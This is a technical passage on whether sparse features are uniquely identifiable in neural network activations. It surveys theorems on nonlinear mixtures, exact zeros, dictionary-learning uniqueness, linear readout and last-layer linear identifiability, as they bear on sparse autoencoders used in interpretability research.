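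Such a test requires concepts that the analyst can already name and vary separately. Uniqueness theorems are meant for finding sources without labels, so the analyst would have to assume that the unnamed concepts behave like the named ones.

The result would also depend on the coordinates. Rotating the activation space keeps perpendicular columns perpendicular but generally destroys sparsity, and can also spoil the diversity of the rows. Whitening can create or destroy perpendicular columns, as in the two-source example. A finding that J is sparse would therefore apply to the individual entries of the activation vector, and might not hold for other directions in the same space. By contrast, a piecewise affine map stays piecewise affine under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

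The network's architecture settles part of the question. We know the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, so we can read off the weighted sums without estimating an unknown sensor distortion at that step. We can also check whether all the network's operations are piecewise affine. But the map from concepts to activations also includes the process that turns concepts into text, which the architecture does not restrict.

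Like the theorems on auxiliary variables, all these results assume at least as many observed variables as sources, so they don't cover a dictionary with more features than the activation vector has entries.

Without labels, the analyst can only check whether some function in the class fits the activations and gives outputs with the assumed properties. Finding such a function would not confirm the assumption, though failing to find one would be evidence against it if training had reached the best available fit.

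## Whether sparse sources identify a nonlinear mixture

Restricting the mixing function is one way to make sources identifiable. Researchers who look for features in neural networks more often assume that the sources are sparse. "Sparse" has two meanings, which have different consequences when the mixture is nonlinear.

A source can be called sparse if its density has a sharp peak at zero, or if it is exactly zero on most inputs. A Laplace source is sparse only in the first sense. With variance 1, it lies within 0.1 of zero about 13% of the time, compared with 8% for a Gaussian source of the same variance, but it is exactly zero with probability 0. When sources are sparse in the second sense, only a few are *active*, or nonzero, at once. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would be sparse in this sense if it were zero on every text about another subject.

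Sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on Σ|zᵢ|, which is, up to constants, the negative log density of independent Laplace variables. Their encoders also set most coefficients to exactly zero.

### A peak at zero is not enough

The rotation of converted Gaussians works for Laplace sources too, so a peaked density does not identify them.

However, the resulting map is not perfectly smooth. Its second derivatives jump because the Laplace density has a *kink* at zero, where its slope changes abruptly (from 1 to −1 if the variance is 1). Requiring a smoother mixing function would not rule out every rival solution, because some have continuous derivatives of every order. One such solution moves only points where both sources are positive. There, the formula 1 − exp(−√2 s) smoothly converts each source to a uniform variable, so we can apply the local twist from the unit square and then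 convert back. The twist used earlier moves the sources (0.16, 0.65) to about (0.23, 0.22). If the disc stays clear of the square's edges and the angle fades smoothly enough, the whole map is infinitely smooth and the new variables are again independent Laplace variables.

### Kinks and analytic mixing functions

Manring and Huang (2026) proved in *Kinks vs. Smoothness* that a slightly stronger form of smoothness, real analyticity, is enough. A function is *real analytic* if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials and cosines are real analytic, and so are neural networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, softplus and GELU.

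Their theorem assumes that the mixing function and its inverse are real analytic and that the sources are independent with the same known density. The logarithm of this density must consist of finitely many analytic pieces, with a change of slope wherever two pieces meet, and must satisfy a technical condition on the middle pieces. The Laplace and triangular distributions meet these requirements. Under these assumptions, the analyst can recover the sources up to order, sign and a constant shift.

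The proof is simplest for Laplace sources with variance 1. Let h be the map from the true sources to a rival set with the same distribution, and let J be its Jacobian. The formula for a change of variables gives

√2 Σᵢ|hᵢ(s)| − √2 Σᵢ|sᵢ| = log|det J(s)|.

Since h is analytic and invertible, the right side is analytic and so has no kinks. But Σ|sᵢ| has a kink wherever a true source is zero, so Σ|hᵢ(s)| must have a kink there to cancel it. Σ|hᵢ(s)| can have a kink only where some rival source is zero.

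The kinks that cover the surface sᵢ = 0, which is a line if there are two sources, must come from finitely many rival sources. An analytic function on this surface is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no area (or no length, for a line), so at least one rival source must be zero on the whole surface. Two rival sources cannot both be zero there, because both would then vary only with sᵢ at those points, and h would not be invertible. Each surface on which a true source is zero therefore maps to a surface on which exactly one rival source is zero.

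That rival source must have the form r(s)sᵢ, where r is analytic and never zero. Removing the other terms leaves (|r| − 1)|sᵢ|, which must still be analytic near sᵢ = 0. This equals (|r| − 1)sᵢ when sᵢ > 0 and −(|r| − 1)sᵢ when sᵢ < 0. An analytic function must have the same formula on both sides, so |r| = 1, and the rival source is sᵢ or −sᵢ. For other densities, Manring and Huang reach this conclusion by comparing Taylor coefficients.

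They describe their assumptions as the dual of those in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva and colleagues, 2022), where the mixing function is piecewise affine and the source density is an analytic mixture of Gaussians. Kivva and colleagues' theorem therefore has kinks only in the mixing function, while theirs has kinks only in the density. If neither has kinks, the sources may not be identifiable, and converting them to Gaussians and then rotating them gives an analytic counterexample.

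Uniqueness also fails if both source densities have kinks. The joint density of two Laplace sources is constant on every diamond |s₁| + |s₂| = t, and we can move each point one sixteenth of the way around its diamond. Where both sources stay positive, this sends (s₁, s₂) to (s₁ − t/4, s₂ + t/4), so (3, 1) becomes (2, 2). The map is continuous, invertible and piecewise linear. It also preserves area, so the joint density doesn't change, and the new variables are still independent Laplace variables even though each depends on both old ones.

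### Recovery in experiments

Manring and Huang tested the theorem on simulated mixtures using normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks. The table shows the average correlation between recovered and true sources for one kind of mixture, in which a random matrix mixed the sources and a wavy function distorted each observed variable. Each network used tanh activations and trained on 5,000 samples.

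| Source distribution | Does the theorem apply? | 15 sources | 25 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Yes | 0.965 | 0.953 |
| Mixture of two Laplace distributions | Yes | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Gaussian | No | 0.514 | 0.417 |
| Gamma | No | 0.511 | 0.432 |
| Triangular | Yes | 0.453 | 0.385 |
| Laplace cut off at −2 and 2 | Yes | 0.484 | 0.400 |

The method failed for the last two distributions even though the theorem covers them. Manring and Huang had expected this, because analytic functions, like piecewise affine ones, can closely approximate the spurious solutions on a bounded region. They added a final tanh layer for these two distributions, so comparing them with the full Laplace distribution does not isolate the effect of the cut-off.

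In their view, the approximation problem does not affect unbounded distributions such as the Laplace. But any finite data set lies in a bounded region, so close approximations of spurious solutions exist for Laplace data too. The high scores for Laplace sources therefore also depend on which solutions training tends to find, which the theorem does not cover.

Another comparison kept the Laplace sources and changed the activation function. With five sources and the same kind of mixture, tanh networks scored 0.944, and networks with the piecewise linear "leaky ReLU" activation scored 0.143. This fits the theory, but 0.143 is suspiciously low, because rotating five uncorrelated sources of equal variance can't reduce the average correlation below 1/√5, or about 0.45. The leaky ReLU networks probably also trained badly.

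The researchers then fitted ten networks from different random starts to the daily returns of 15 companies' shares. The sources found by different networks had an average correlation of 0.87 under a Laplace assumption and 0.52 under a Gaussian one. This is evidence that the Laplace assumption makes the answer more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, because nobody knows the true sources of share returns.

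The theorem does not allow more sources than observed variables, which excludes the usual case for SAEs. Manring and Huang treat SAEs as a separate line of research. The theorem also does not cover exponentially distributed sources, which are never negative, like the coefficients of many SAEs. The exponential density is smooth for all positive values, so it has no kink to detect.

### What exact zeros reveal

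Exact zeros provide information that a peaked density doesn't. The following argument about how far that information goes is not from a published paper.

Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are each zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Neither is active on 81% of inputs, exactly one is active on 18%, and both are active on 1%. Let f be any smooth invertible mixing function. All inputs without an active source give the same observation, f(0, 0). Observations with only s₁ active lie on one curve, those with only s₂ active lie on another, and those with both active spread over a two-dimensional region.

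An analyst can find the two curves because they have no area but contain 18% of the data. Rival sources with the same distribution must give the same curves. This is because a smooth invertible map sends curves to curves, and the only curves with positive probability are those where one source is active. The analyst can therefore tell which sources are active on every input, up to their order, and can also recover the value of a source when it is active alone. For example, if 30% of the points on a curve lie between f(0, 0) and a given point, the active source equals 0.3 there.

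When both sources are active, the data do not determine their values. Applying the local twist to the unit square leaves every input with a zero unchanged and adds no zeros, and the values are still independent and uniform when both sources are active. The twisted sources therefore have exactly the same joint distribution and zeros as the true ones, but they mix the two true values inside the disc.

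In a linear mixture, the observation for two active sources is the sum of the observations for each source alone, so the lines traced by the individual sources determine everything between them. An arbitrary smooth function need not be additive, so the curves traced by the individual sources don't determine the region between them.

In this example, the twist changes only about 0.8% of inputs, because the two sources are rarely active together. With more sources, we can twist many pairs, each regardless of what the other sources do. If each source is active on 10% of inputs, at least two are active together on 26% of inputs with ten sources, and on 97% with 50.

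The argument also holds when the sources' values are not uniform or independent. Suppose two or more sources are sometimes active together, and no other source is ever active at the same time as all of them. If their values have a smooth, positive density, a twist in a small part of the region where they are all active can preserve that density without affecting any other combination of active sources. This also works when there are more sources than observed variables, as long as different sparse inputs give different observations. The twist is impossible only if no two sources are ever active together.

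### What an analytic mixing function adds

The twist is the identity map outside its disc. An analytic function that equals the identity on any open region must equal it everywhere, because its Taylor series there determine the rest of the function. An analytic twist would therefore be the identity inside the disc as well. So if both the true and the rival mixing functions have to be analytic, the local twist is not allowed.

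In practice, this excludes less than it seems to. Suppose a twist rotates each point by an angle of 180° × exp(−100r²), where r is the point's distance from the centre of the square. This twist is analytic and preserves area, and it rotates points near the centre by almost 180°. On the edges, where one source is zero, it moves points by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. No realistic data set could distinguish such a small deviation from an exact zero.

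For some distributions there are exact analytic rivals too. We can modify the contour flow of Buchholz and colleagues so that it keeps every zero in place. Suppose that each source, when active, follows an exponential distribution with density e^(−s), and that the two values are independent. Let each point move with the velocity

(2s₁²s₂(1 − s₂)e^(−s₁−s₂), −2s₁s₂²(1 − s₁)e^(−s₁−s₂)).

Both components of the velocity are zero if either source is zero, so these points stay where they are. All other points circulate around (1, 1). The velocity multiplied by the density has zero divergence, so as much probability enters any small area as leaves it, and the distribution stays the same. If we stop the flow at the right moment, the point (2, 1) ends up at about (1.66, 1.66). The resulting map is analytic because the velocity is.

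If active values follow a Laplace distribution instead, no such alternative solution exists. Inputs on which all sources are active then satisfy the conditions of Manring and Huang's theorem, so the map is unique up to the order and sign of the sources. This uniqueness comes from the kink in the Laplace density and does not require the sources to have exact zeros.

### Published results on exact zeros

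*A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies data in which each observation depends on only some of the hidden variables. The paper's example is a car park photographed on different days, when different cars are present. A variable is zero in the model when its car is absent.

The first result is for linear mixtures. It assumes that, for any two variables, each is sometimes active while the other is zero. If a linear unmixing loses no information and its outputs have no more nonzero values on average than the true variables, it recovers those variables up to order and scale. This works because a weighted sum of several variables is almost never zero when any of them is active, so it is nonzero more often than any one of them alone. The variables may depend on each other, and the pattern of zeros may depend on their values.

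Xu and colleagues then show that the result fails for nonlinear mixtures. In their counterexample, z₁ and z₂ are independent, each is zero half the time, and active values are Gaussian. The mixing function simplifies to

x₁ = 2 sinh(z₁/√2) cosh(z₂/√2), x₂ = 2 sinh(z₂/√2) cosh(z₁/√2).

Since sinh(0) = 0 and cosh is never zero, x₁ is zero exactly when z₁ is, and likewise for x₂ and z₂. An analyst who looked only for sparsity could accept x₁ and x₂ as the sources, although each depends on both true variables when both are active.

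This function is analytic, but unlike the twist, it changes the joint distribution. When both variables are active, the mean of x₁²x₂² is about 718, but it would be about 41 if they were independent. An analyst who also required independence would therefore reject x₁ and x₂. The twist supports a stronger conclusion because it preserves the zeros, the independence and the exact distribution of every source.

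Xu and colleagues get a positive result for nonlinear mixtures by assuming that the mixing function is piecewise linear and that the hidden variables are Gaussian before any are set to zero. The pattern of zeros must not depend on the variables' values, and the analyst must know which observations share a pattern, though not which variables are zero in it. The recovered variables must also be Gaussian within each group of observations that share a pattern. These assumptions leave only a linear ambiguity, as in the work of Kivva and colleagues, and sparsity then removes it.

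In simulations with ten variables, half of them active at a time, the average correlation with the true variables was 0.996 for linear mixtures. For piecewise linear mixtures with ten layers, it was 0.35, or 0.80 when the researchers also gave the method the true pattern of zeros during training. They attribute the poor result to their training objective, which matched only the skewness and kurtosis of a Gaussian. The experiment therefore shows that the method is hard to apply, but it is not evidence against the theorem.

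The closest published parallel to the twist argument concerns jumps in a density rather than exact zeros. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse can neither create nor remove such a jump. If the density of the sources jumps along lines that form a suitable grid parallel to the axes, an analyst can find the grid in the data and determine which cell each observation came from, up to the order and direction of the axes. The sources don't have to be independent. But the theorem does not determine where a point lies within its cell, and a twist inside a cell would leave the grid unchanged. As in the twist argument, the data identify a discrete property of each input but not the exact values of the sources.

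Labels can supply the missing information about values. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, allow any smooth invertible function from the hidden variables to the inputs, but assume that the probability of each label depends on the hidden variables through a linear map followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They prove that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss and its representation has enough dimensions, the representation is a linear function of the hidden variables, apart from components that do not affect the output. A nonlinearly distorted representation would predict the labels less well, because a linear readout could not undo the distortion. The labels therefore remove the nonlinearity, and sparsity only has to resolve the remaining linear mixture. If at most k variables are active at once and the linear map never sends two different k-sparse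 vectors to the same point, the representation determines every variable, even if there are more variables than dimensions.

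## Why sparse features are unique in a linear representation

If the mixing function can be any smooth map, exact zeros show which sources are active but do not fix their values when several are active together. A linear mixing function removes this freedom, even with more sources than observed variables, which is the usual case for sparse autoencoders. Write an activation vector x with n entries as

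x = Az = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the columns of the dictionary A are the directions d₁, …, d_m, and m is larger than n. The code z is k-sparse, so at most k of its entries are nonzero.

If we know the dictionary A, the equation puts n conditions on m unknowns, and without sparsity infinitely many codes would satisfy it. Interpretability researchers don't know A either, so they need a collection of activation vectors to determine both A and the codes.

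### Recovering the code from a known dictionary

The *spark* of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, use it in a short proof of uniqueness. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ produce the same x. Then

A(z − z′) = Az − Az′ = 0.

The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Unless it is zero, it gives a linear dependence among at most 2k columns, which is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k. So z = z′.

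The condition is also necessary for every k-sparse code to be unique. If some 2k or fewer columns are linearly dependent, we can move half the terms of the dependence to the other side of the equation. This gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector, as Candes and Tao point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2004).

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k can be at most n/2. A matrix with independent Gaussian entries has the maximum spark with probability 1. In 1,000 dimensions, a random Gaussian dictionary of any size therefore uniquely determines every code with up to 500 active features.

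For a dictionary learned from data, deciding whether the spark exceeds 2k is NP-hard, as Garfinkle and Hillar note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), so no polynomial-time method is known. A faster check uses the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so codes are unique if k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2. Under the same condition, minimising Σ|zᵢ| subject to Az = x finds the code. But with 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is at least 0.03, so the check guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 17 at best. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 lowers this to k = 1.

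Spark also takes no account of noise. Suppose two directions of length 1 are one degree apart. They are linearly independent, but the vectors d₁ and d₂ differ by only 0.017, while their codes differ by 1.41. A small error in x could make one feature look like the other. Candes and Tao measure this with the *restricted isometry constant* δ_k, the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

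holds for every k-sparse z. A matrix has the *restricted isometry property* if this constant is small enough, which means that A nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Applying the left inequality to z − z′ gives

‖Az − Az′‖² ≥ (1 − δ_2k)‖z − z′‖².

If δ_2k is less than 1, two different k-sparse codes cannot produce the same vector. The smaller δ_2k is, the further apart their vectors must be. In the one-degree example, δ₂ is at least 0.9998, so the guarantee leaves almost no margin for noise.

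### Three directions in the plane

Let n = 2 and m = 3, with

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1).

Any two of these vectors are independent, but d₁ + d₂ − d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. For k = 1, the spark exceeds 2k, so every code is unique. Each activation vector lies on one of three lines through the origin. The line identifies the active feature, and the position on the line gives the feature's strength.

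For k = 2, the spark is too small. The vector (2, 1) has three 2-sparse codes:

(2, 1) = 2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + d₃ = 2d₃ − d₂.

Ruling out negative coefficients would still leave two codes. A sparsity penalty would select one, but not necessarily the one that generated the vector. With d₃ scaled to length 1, the absolute coefficients of the three codes sum to 3, 2.41 and 3.83, so the penalty selects the second code whichever one generated the vector.

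The same is true of the dictionary. When k = 1, a scatter plot of many samples shows three lines, which give the dictionary's directions. When k = 2, the samples can fill the plane, and any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct all of them.

### Recovering the dictionary from the data

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that sufficiently varied samples determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns. Call the set of active features in a code its *support*. There are C(m, k) = m!/(k!(m − k)!) possible supports of size k. Besides a spark greater than 2k, the theorem has four conditions:

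- Every code has exactly k nonzero entries.
- Every possible support occurs in at least k + 1 samples.
- Any k + 1 codes with the same support span a k-dimensional space.
- Any k + 1 codes that do not all have the same support span k + 1 dimensions.

The proof by Aharon and colleagues assumes that any alternative dictionary and its codes also meet these conditions, so it doesn't rule out alternatives that violate them. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removes this assumption. It allows the alternative to be any dictionary with m columns that reconstructs the data from k-sparse codes.

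One example with k = 2 has five feature directions in four dimensions: the four coordinate axes and (1, 1, 1, 1). Any four of them are linearly independent, so the spark is 5. The five features form ten pairs, and the samples for each pair lie in a plane through the origin. Any two samples lie in a common plane through the origin, but three samples that don't all have the same support do so only by coincidence. An analyst can therefore find the ten planes from three samples per pair, or 30 in all.

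The intersections of the planes then give the feature directions. The planes for {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5} all contain the line along d₁. The planes for {1, 2} and {3, 4} meet only at the origin, because any other shared vector would have two 2-sparse codes. The ten planes therefore meet in exactly five lines, one per feature, and each line lies in four planes.

Hillar and Sommer prove the general case in three steps.

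1. Take k·C(m, k) samples for each support, choosing the values so that any k of them are independent. A rival has only C(m, k) supports available, so at least k of these samples must share a rival support. They span the true k-dimensional subspace, and the rival's subspace contains them and has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are the same.
2. Intersect subspaces whose supports differ in one feature. A vector in both has only one k-sparse code, so it uses only the shared features, and the intersection has k − 1 dimensions.
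3. Repeat until only lines are left. The rival's directions must lie along the same m lines as the true ones, so they can differ only in order and scale. The uniqueness of codes for a known dictionary then fixes every code.

The number of samples grows rapidly with m and k. The table gives numbers of samples that are sufficient for 100 features with two active at a time.

| Result | Samples | For m = 100, k = 2 |
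|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, with conditions on the rival | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 14,850 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes for a given dictionary | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 14,850 |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes that works for every suitable dictionary | k·C(m, k)² | 49,005,000 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, only m different supports | m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m | 495,100 |

For 10,000 features with ten active at once, even the formula that gives the smallest sample count requires about 3 × 10³⁴ samples. No collection of text is that large, so these theorems cannot directly guarantee that a language model's dictionary is unique. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data.

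They also describe an experiment on natural images. A random matrix compressed patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half as many numbers, and sparse coding then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Uniqueness predicts this result if image patches are sparse linear combinations of fixed patterns, which is only approximately true of real patches. The result also suggests that a correct dictionary can look meaningless.

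### Which combinations of features must occur

Real text does not contain every combination of features, but Garfinkle and Hillar show that sparse features can still be unique if, for each feature, the supports containing it have no other feature in common. They also assume that every feature appears in the same number of supports. If 100 features form a 10 by 10 grid, the ten rows and ten columns are enough as supports, because each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column.

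Without some condition of this kind, the features are not unique. Suppose the features for courts and judges, with directions d₁ and d₂, are always active together. The data then determine the plane that d₁ and d₂ span but not the two directions within it, because d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ can reconstruct every vector with no more nonzero coefficients.

Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the dictionary can be unique even when some codes are not. For example, the dictionary could consist of the five coordinate axes in five dimensions, d₁ to d₅, and a sixth direction, d₆ = d₁ + d₃ + d₅. The six features are arranged in a circle, and only neighbouring pairs are active together. The spark is 4, which is too small to guarantee unique codes for k = 2, and d₆ − d₅ can also be written as d₁ + d₃. Enough samples still determine all six directions, because the planes that occur in the data identify them.

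The analyst also has to limit the size of the dictionary, because with as many columns as samples, each sample can have its own direction and a code with one nonzero entry. But in the grid example, an analyst who allows 110 columns instead of 100 is still guaranteed to recover at least 90 of the true directions. In general, an analyst who allows m̄ columns instead of m is guaranteed to recover at least m − (r − 1)(m̄ − m) true directions, as long as m̄(r − 1) is less than mr.

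### Where the proofs depend on linearity

| Step | What linearity provides | What fails for a curved map f |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two codes for one vector | Az = Az′ implies A(z − z′) = 0, so counting dependent columns is enough | f(z) = f(z′) implies nothing about f(z − z′), so we have to assume that f keeps sparse codes apart |
| Locating the samples with one support | They lie in a flat subspace, which k independent samples determine | They lie on a curved surface, which no finite number of samples determines |
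| Matching the rival's subspaces | Two k-dimensional subspaces that share k independent vectors are identical | Two surfaces can share any finite number of points and still differ |
| Assigning values to active features | Each vector is the sum of its parts along the known lines | The curves for single features do not determine the values when several are active |

The last step fails even if the data really do come from a linear dictionary, once the analyst allows a curved map in the description. Take any data x = Az and define new codes by

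z₁′ = z₁ exp(z₂), with z₂′ = z₂ and all other entries unchanged.

This change of code is smooth and invertible, and z₁′ is zero exactly when z₁ is. Every new code therefore has the same support as the old one. The new description rebuilds every activation vector exactly, as

x = z₁′ exp(−z₂′)d₁ + z₂′d₂ + … + z_m′d_m.

If the true strengths are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, the new strength of feature 1 is about 1.65. Both descriptions have the same planes and lines in the data but assign different values within the plane of d₁ and d₂. The new codes have a different distribution, which doesn't matter here because these theorems don't assume one. Even an analyst who knows the distribution can be misled by a local twist like the one in the last section.

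Linearity alone does not make the features unique either, since any invertible matrix gives another linear description. Linearity and sparsity are needed together. Hillar and Sommer show that when there are as many features as dimensions, n, and k is less than n, an invertible matrix that turns every k-sparse vector into a k-sparse vector can only reorder and rescale the entries.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general form of this argument. It treats concept extraction as identifying a model with two parts, a distribution of concepts and a mixing process. An alternative set of concepts must fit the assumptions about both parts, so the remaining ambiguity consists of the transformations that both sets of assumptions allow. Here, sparsity allows the exponential change of code and linearity allows any invertible matrix, but only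 reordering and rescaling are allowed by both.

### The conditional form of the claim

We can now state what the theorems prove. Let the activation vectors be the columns of X. Suppose that X = AZ, where A has m columns and a spark greater than 2k, and the columns of Z are k-sparse and sufficiently varied. If X = BW for another dictionary B with m columns and k-sparse codes W, then

B = APΛ and W = Λ⁻¹P⁻¹Z

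for some permutation matrix P and invertible diagonal matrix Λ. In words, if a sufficiently sparse linear description exists, it is the only one of its kind.

The theorem does not prove that a given set of activation vectors has such a description. Garfinkle and Hillar likewise say that a solution is unique "when it exists". The theorem also does not rule out nonlinear descriptions that fit equally well, as the exponential example shows.

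Data can rule out a sparse linear description. N activation vectors of dimension n contain nN numbers, while a dictionary of m directions and its codes, with k active features per vector, have only about nm + kN adjustable ones. With 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 directions and 50 active features, such a model cannot exactly fit more than about 10,500 typical vectors that lack this structure. An exact fit to many more would be strong evidence that the vectors lie on a limited set of flat subspaces. By contrast, the unrestricted nonlinear model fits any data with a positive density.

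Real reconstructions are inexact. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if the true and rival descriptions of each sample differ by at most ε, and ε is small enough, each true direction lies within C₁ε of a suitably rescaled rival direction, where C₁ is a constant they compute. With larger errors, the rival description can lack whole features. If two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, a single direction halfway between them can approximate either feature with an error of about 0.71.

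The result is also relative to k. If we replace d₂ with d₁ + d₂, we can rebuild the data from

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ − z₂)d₁ + z₂(d₁ + d₂).

An input with feature 2 but not feature 1 now needs one more nonzero coefficient. This alternative representation therefore satisfies a limit of k + 1 nonzero coefficients per input, but not a limit of k. So an analyst who sets the limit too high can lose uniqueness even though the data have a k-sparse description.

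Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that training will find the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer point out that any method that rebuilds the data with sufficiently sparse codes must have found the right answer. But the optimisation problem is usually non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution.

### Linear representation and linear readout

The premise x = Az concerns how features combine to form an activation vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish it from *linear accessibility*, which concerns how to get the features back out. A feature zᵢ is linearly accessible if some probe vector bᵢ satisfies

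|⟨bᵢ, x⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

for all the inputs considered. Researchers have often treated the two properties as equivalent.

The three directions in the plane show that a feature can have the first property without the second. With k = 1, the representation is linear and the code is unique. But a linear probe for feature 3 that gives 0 on d₁ and d₂, as it should, also gives 0 on their sum, d₃. If strengths range from −1 to 1, no linear probe can keep its error below one third. A nonlinear method can read the feature perfectly by checking which line the vector lies on.

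Whether decoding is linear or nonlinear affects how many features a layer can hold. For codes with m features, of which at most k are active at once, Garg and colleagues cite classical results showing that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for nonlinear decoding. They prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that k² log m is enough, up to factors that depend on ε. For 10,000 features with ten active, k log(m/k) is about 69 and k² log m is about 921, ignoring constant factors.

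The extra dimensions limit interference. The output of the probe for feature i is

⟨bᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, dᵢ⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ⟨bᵢ, dⱼ⟩,

and the unwanted terms in the sum can all have the same sign. Keeping their total below ε in the simplest construction means keeping each inner product below ε/k, and random directions need on the order of (k/ε)² log m dimensions for that.

This matters for sparse autoencoders because a standard encoder computes each coefficient from a weighted sum, a bias and a simple activation function. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not substantially raise the number of features a layer can hold in this form. A dictionary could therefore determine every code uniquely, including some that no such encoder can compute.

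The probe vector can also point in a different direction from the feature it reads. If d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both features exactly. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to the feature's own direction, though this is impossible if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small. The uniqueness theorems apply to the directions that add up to x (which correspond to an autoencoder's decoder), not to the encoder's weights.

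Features can be read out linearly even when the representation is not linear. If x = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), the first two entries give both features exactly, but x is not a weighted sum of two fixed directions with strengths z₁ and z₂. The probes that read the state of an Othello board with 99% accuracy are therefore good evidence that a linear readout exists, but much weaker evidence that the representation is linear, which the uniqueness theorems assume.

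## Whether training makes a representation linear in the underlying variables

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries assume that activation vectors are linear in the features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training produces this linearity. They say that a network that learns to classify its inputs recovers the underlying variables, or sources, up to an unknown linear map, even if a strongly nonlinear process generated the inputs from the sources. If the sources are sparse, sparse coding can then undo the linear map. Nobody knows the true sources of real data, so they propose judging the recovered features by how interpretable they are, on the assumption that a single source is easier to interpret than a mixture of several.

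One example uses three pictures, showing an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball. In a vision model, adding the activation vectors for the first two pictures gives roughly the vector for the third, whereas adding their pixels gives a blur. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant for activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

Additivity can't hold for everything a network represents. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must do more than add these vectors.

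### Log-odds in the last layer

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The last layer computes an activation vector a(x) for the input x, and each possible label y has an output vector w_y. A softmax turns their inner products into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · a(x)) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′ · a(x)).

In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the possible next tokens. The denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels when we compare a label y with a reference label y₀:

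log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (w_y − w_y₀) · a(x).

The left side is the *log-odds* of y against y₀. The log-odds are linear in the last activation vector, no matter how nonlinear the rest of the network is.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use this to compare two networks that give the same probabilities for every input. Suppose that both have n dimensions in the last layer. Choose a reference label and n others, let ℓ(x) be the vector of their n log-odds, and let the rows of L be the n differences w_y − w_y₀. The two networks have the same log-odds, so

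L a(x) = ℓ(x) = L′ a′(x).

If L and L′ are invertible, then a′(x) = L′⁻¹L a(x), and the two sets of activations differ only by a linear map. Roeder and colleagues call this invertibility requirement the *diversity condition*. It requires at least n + 1 labels, and a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than that. The proof follows the same pattern as the one for auxiliary variables, with labels in place of time segments.

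For example, take a model with three tokens whose output vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its activation vector must be (log 2.5, log 1.5), or about (0.92, 0.41). A second model with output vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) needs the activation vector (0.71, 0.20) to give the same probabilities. If the two models give the same probabilities for every input, the second model's activations are always (a₁ − a₂/2, a₂/2), where a₁ and a₂ are the first model's activations.

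Trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close they come to this relation. After the best linear alignment, the activations of separately trained networks on small photographs became more similar as the researchers added data or widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units. The researchers also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers matched each other better than the three earlier layers tested, as the theory predicts.

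If the theorem gives a′(x) = Ca(x) for two networks, and a(x) = Ds with a sparse code s, then a′(x) = (CD)s, so the second network has the same code with a different dictionary. An invertible C keeps linearly independent columns independent, so the spark doesn't change. But C can change angles and lengths, so two feature directions that are perpendicular in one network can be almost parallel in the other. A sparse autoencoder might therefore separate the features in one network but not in the other, even though the same uniqueness theorem covers both.

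### Linear properties that equivalent models share

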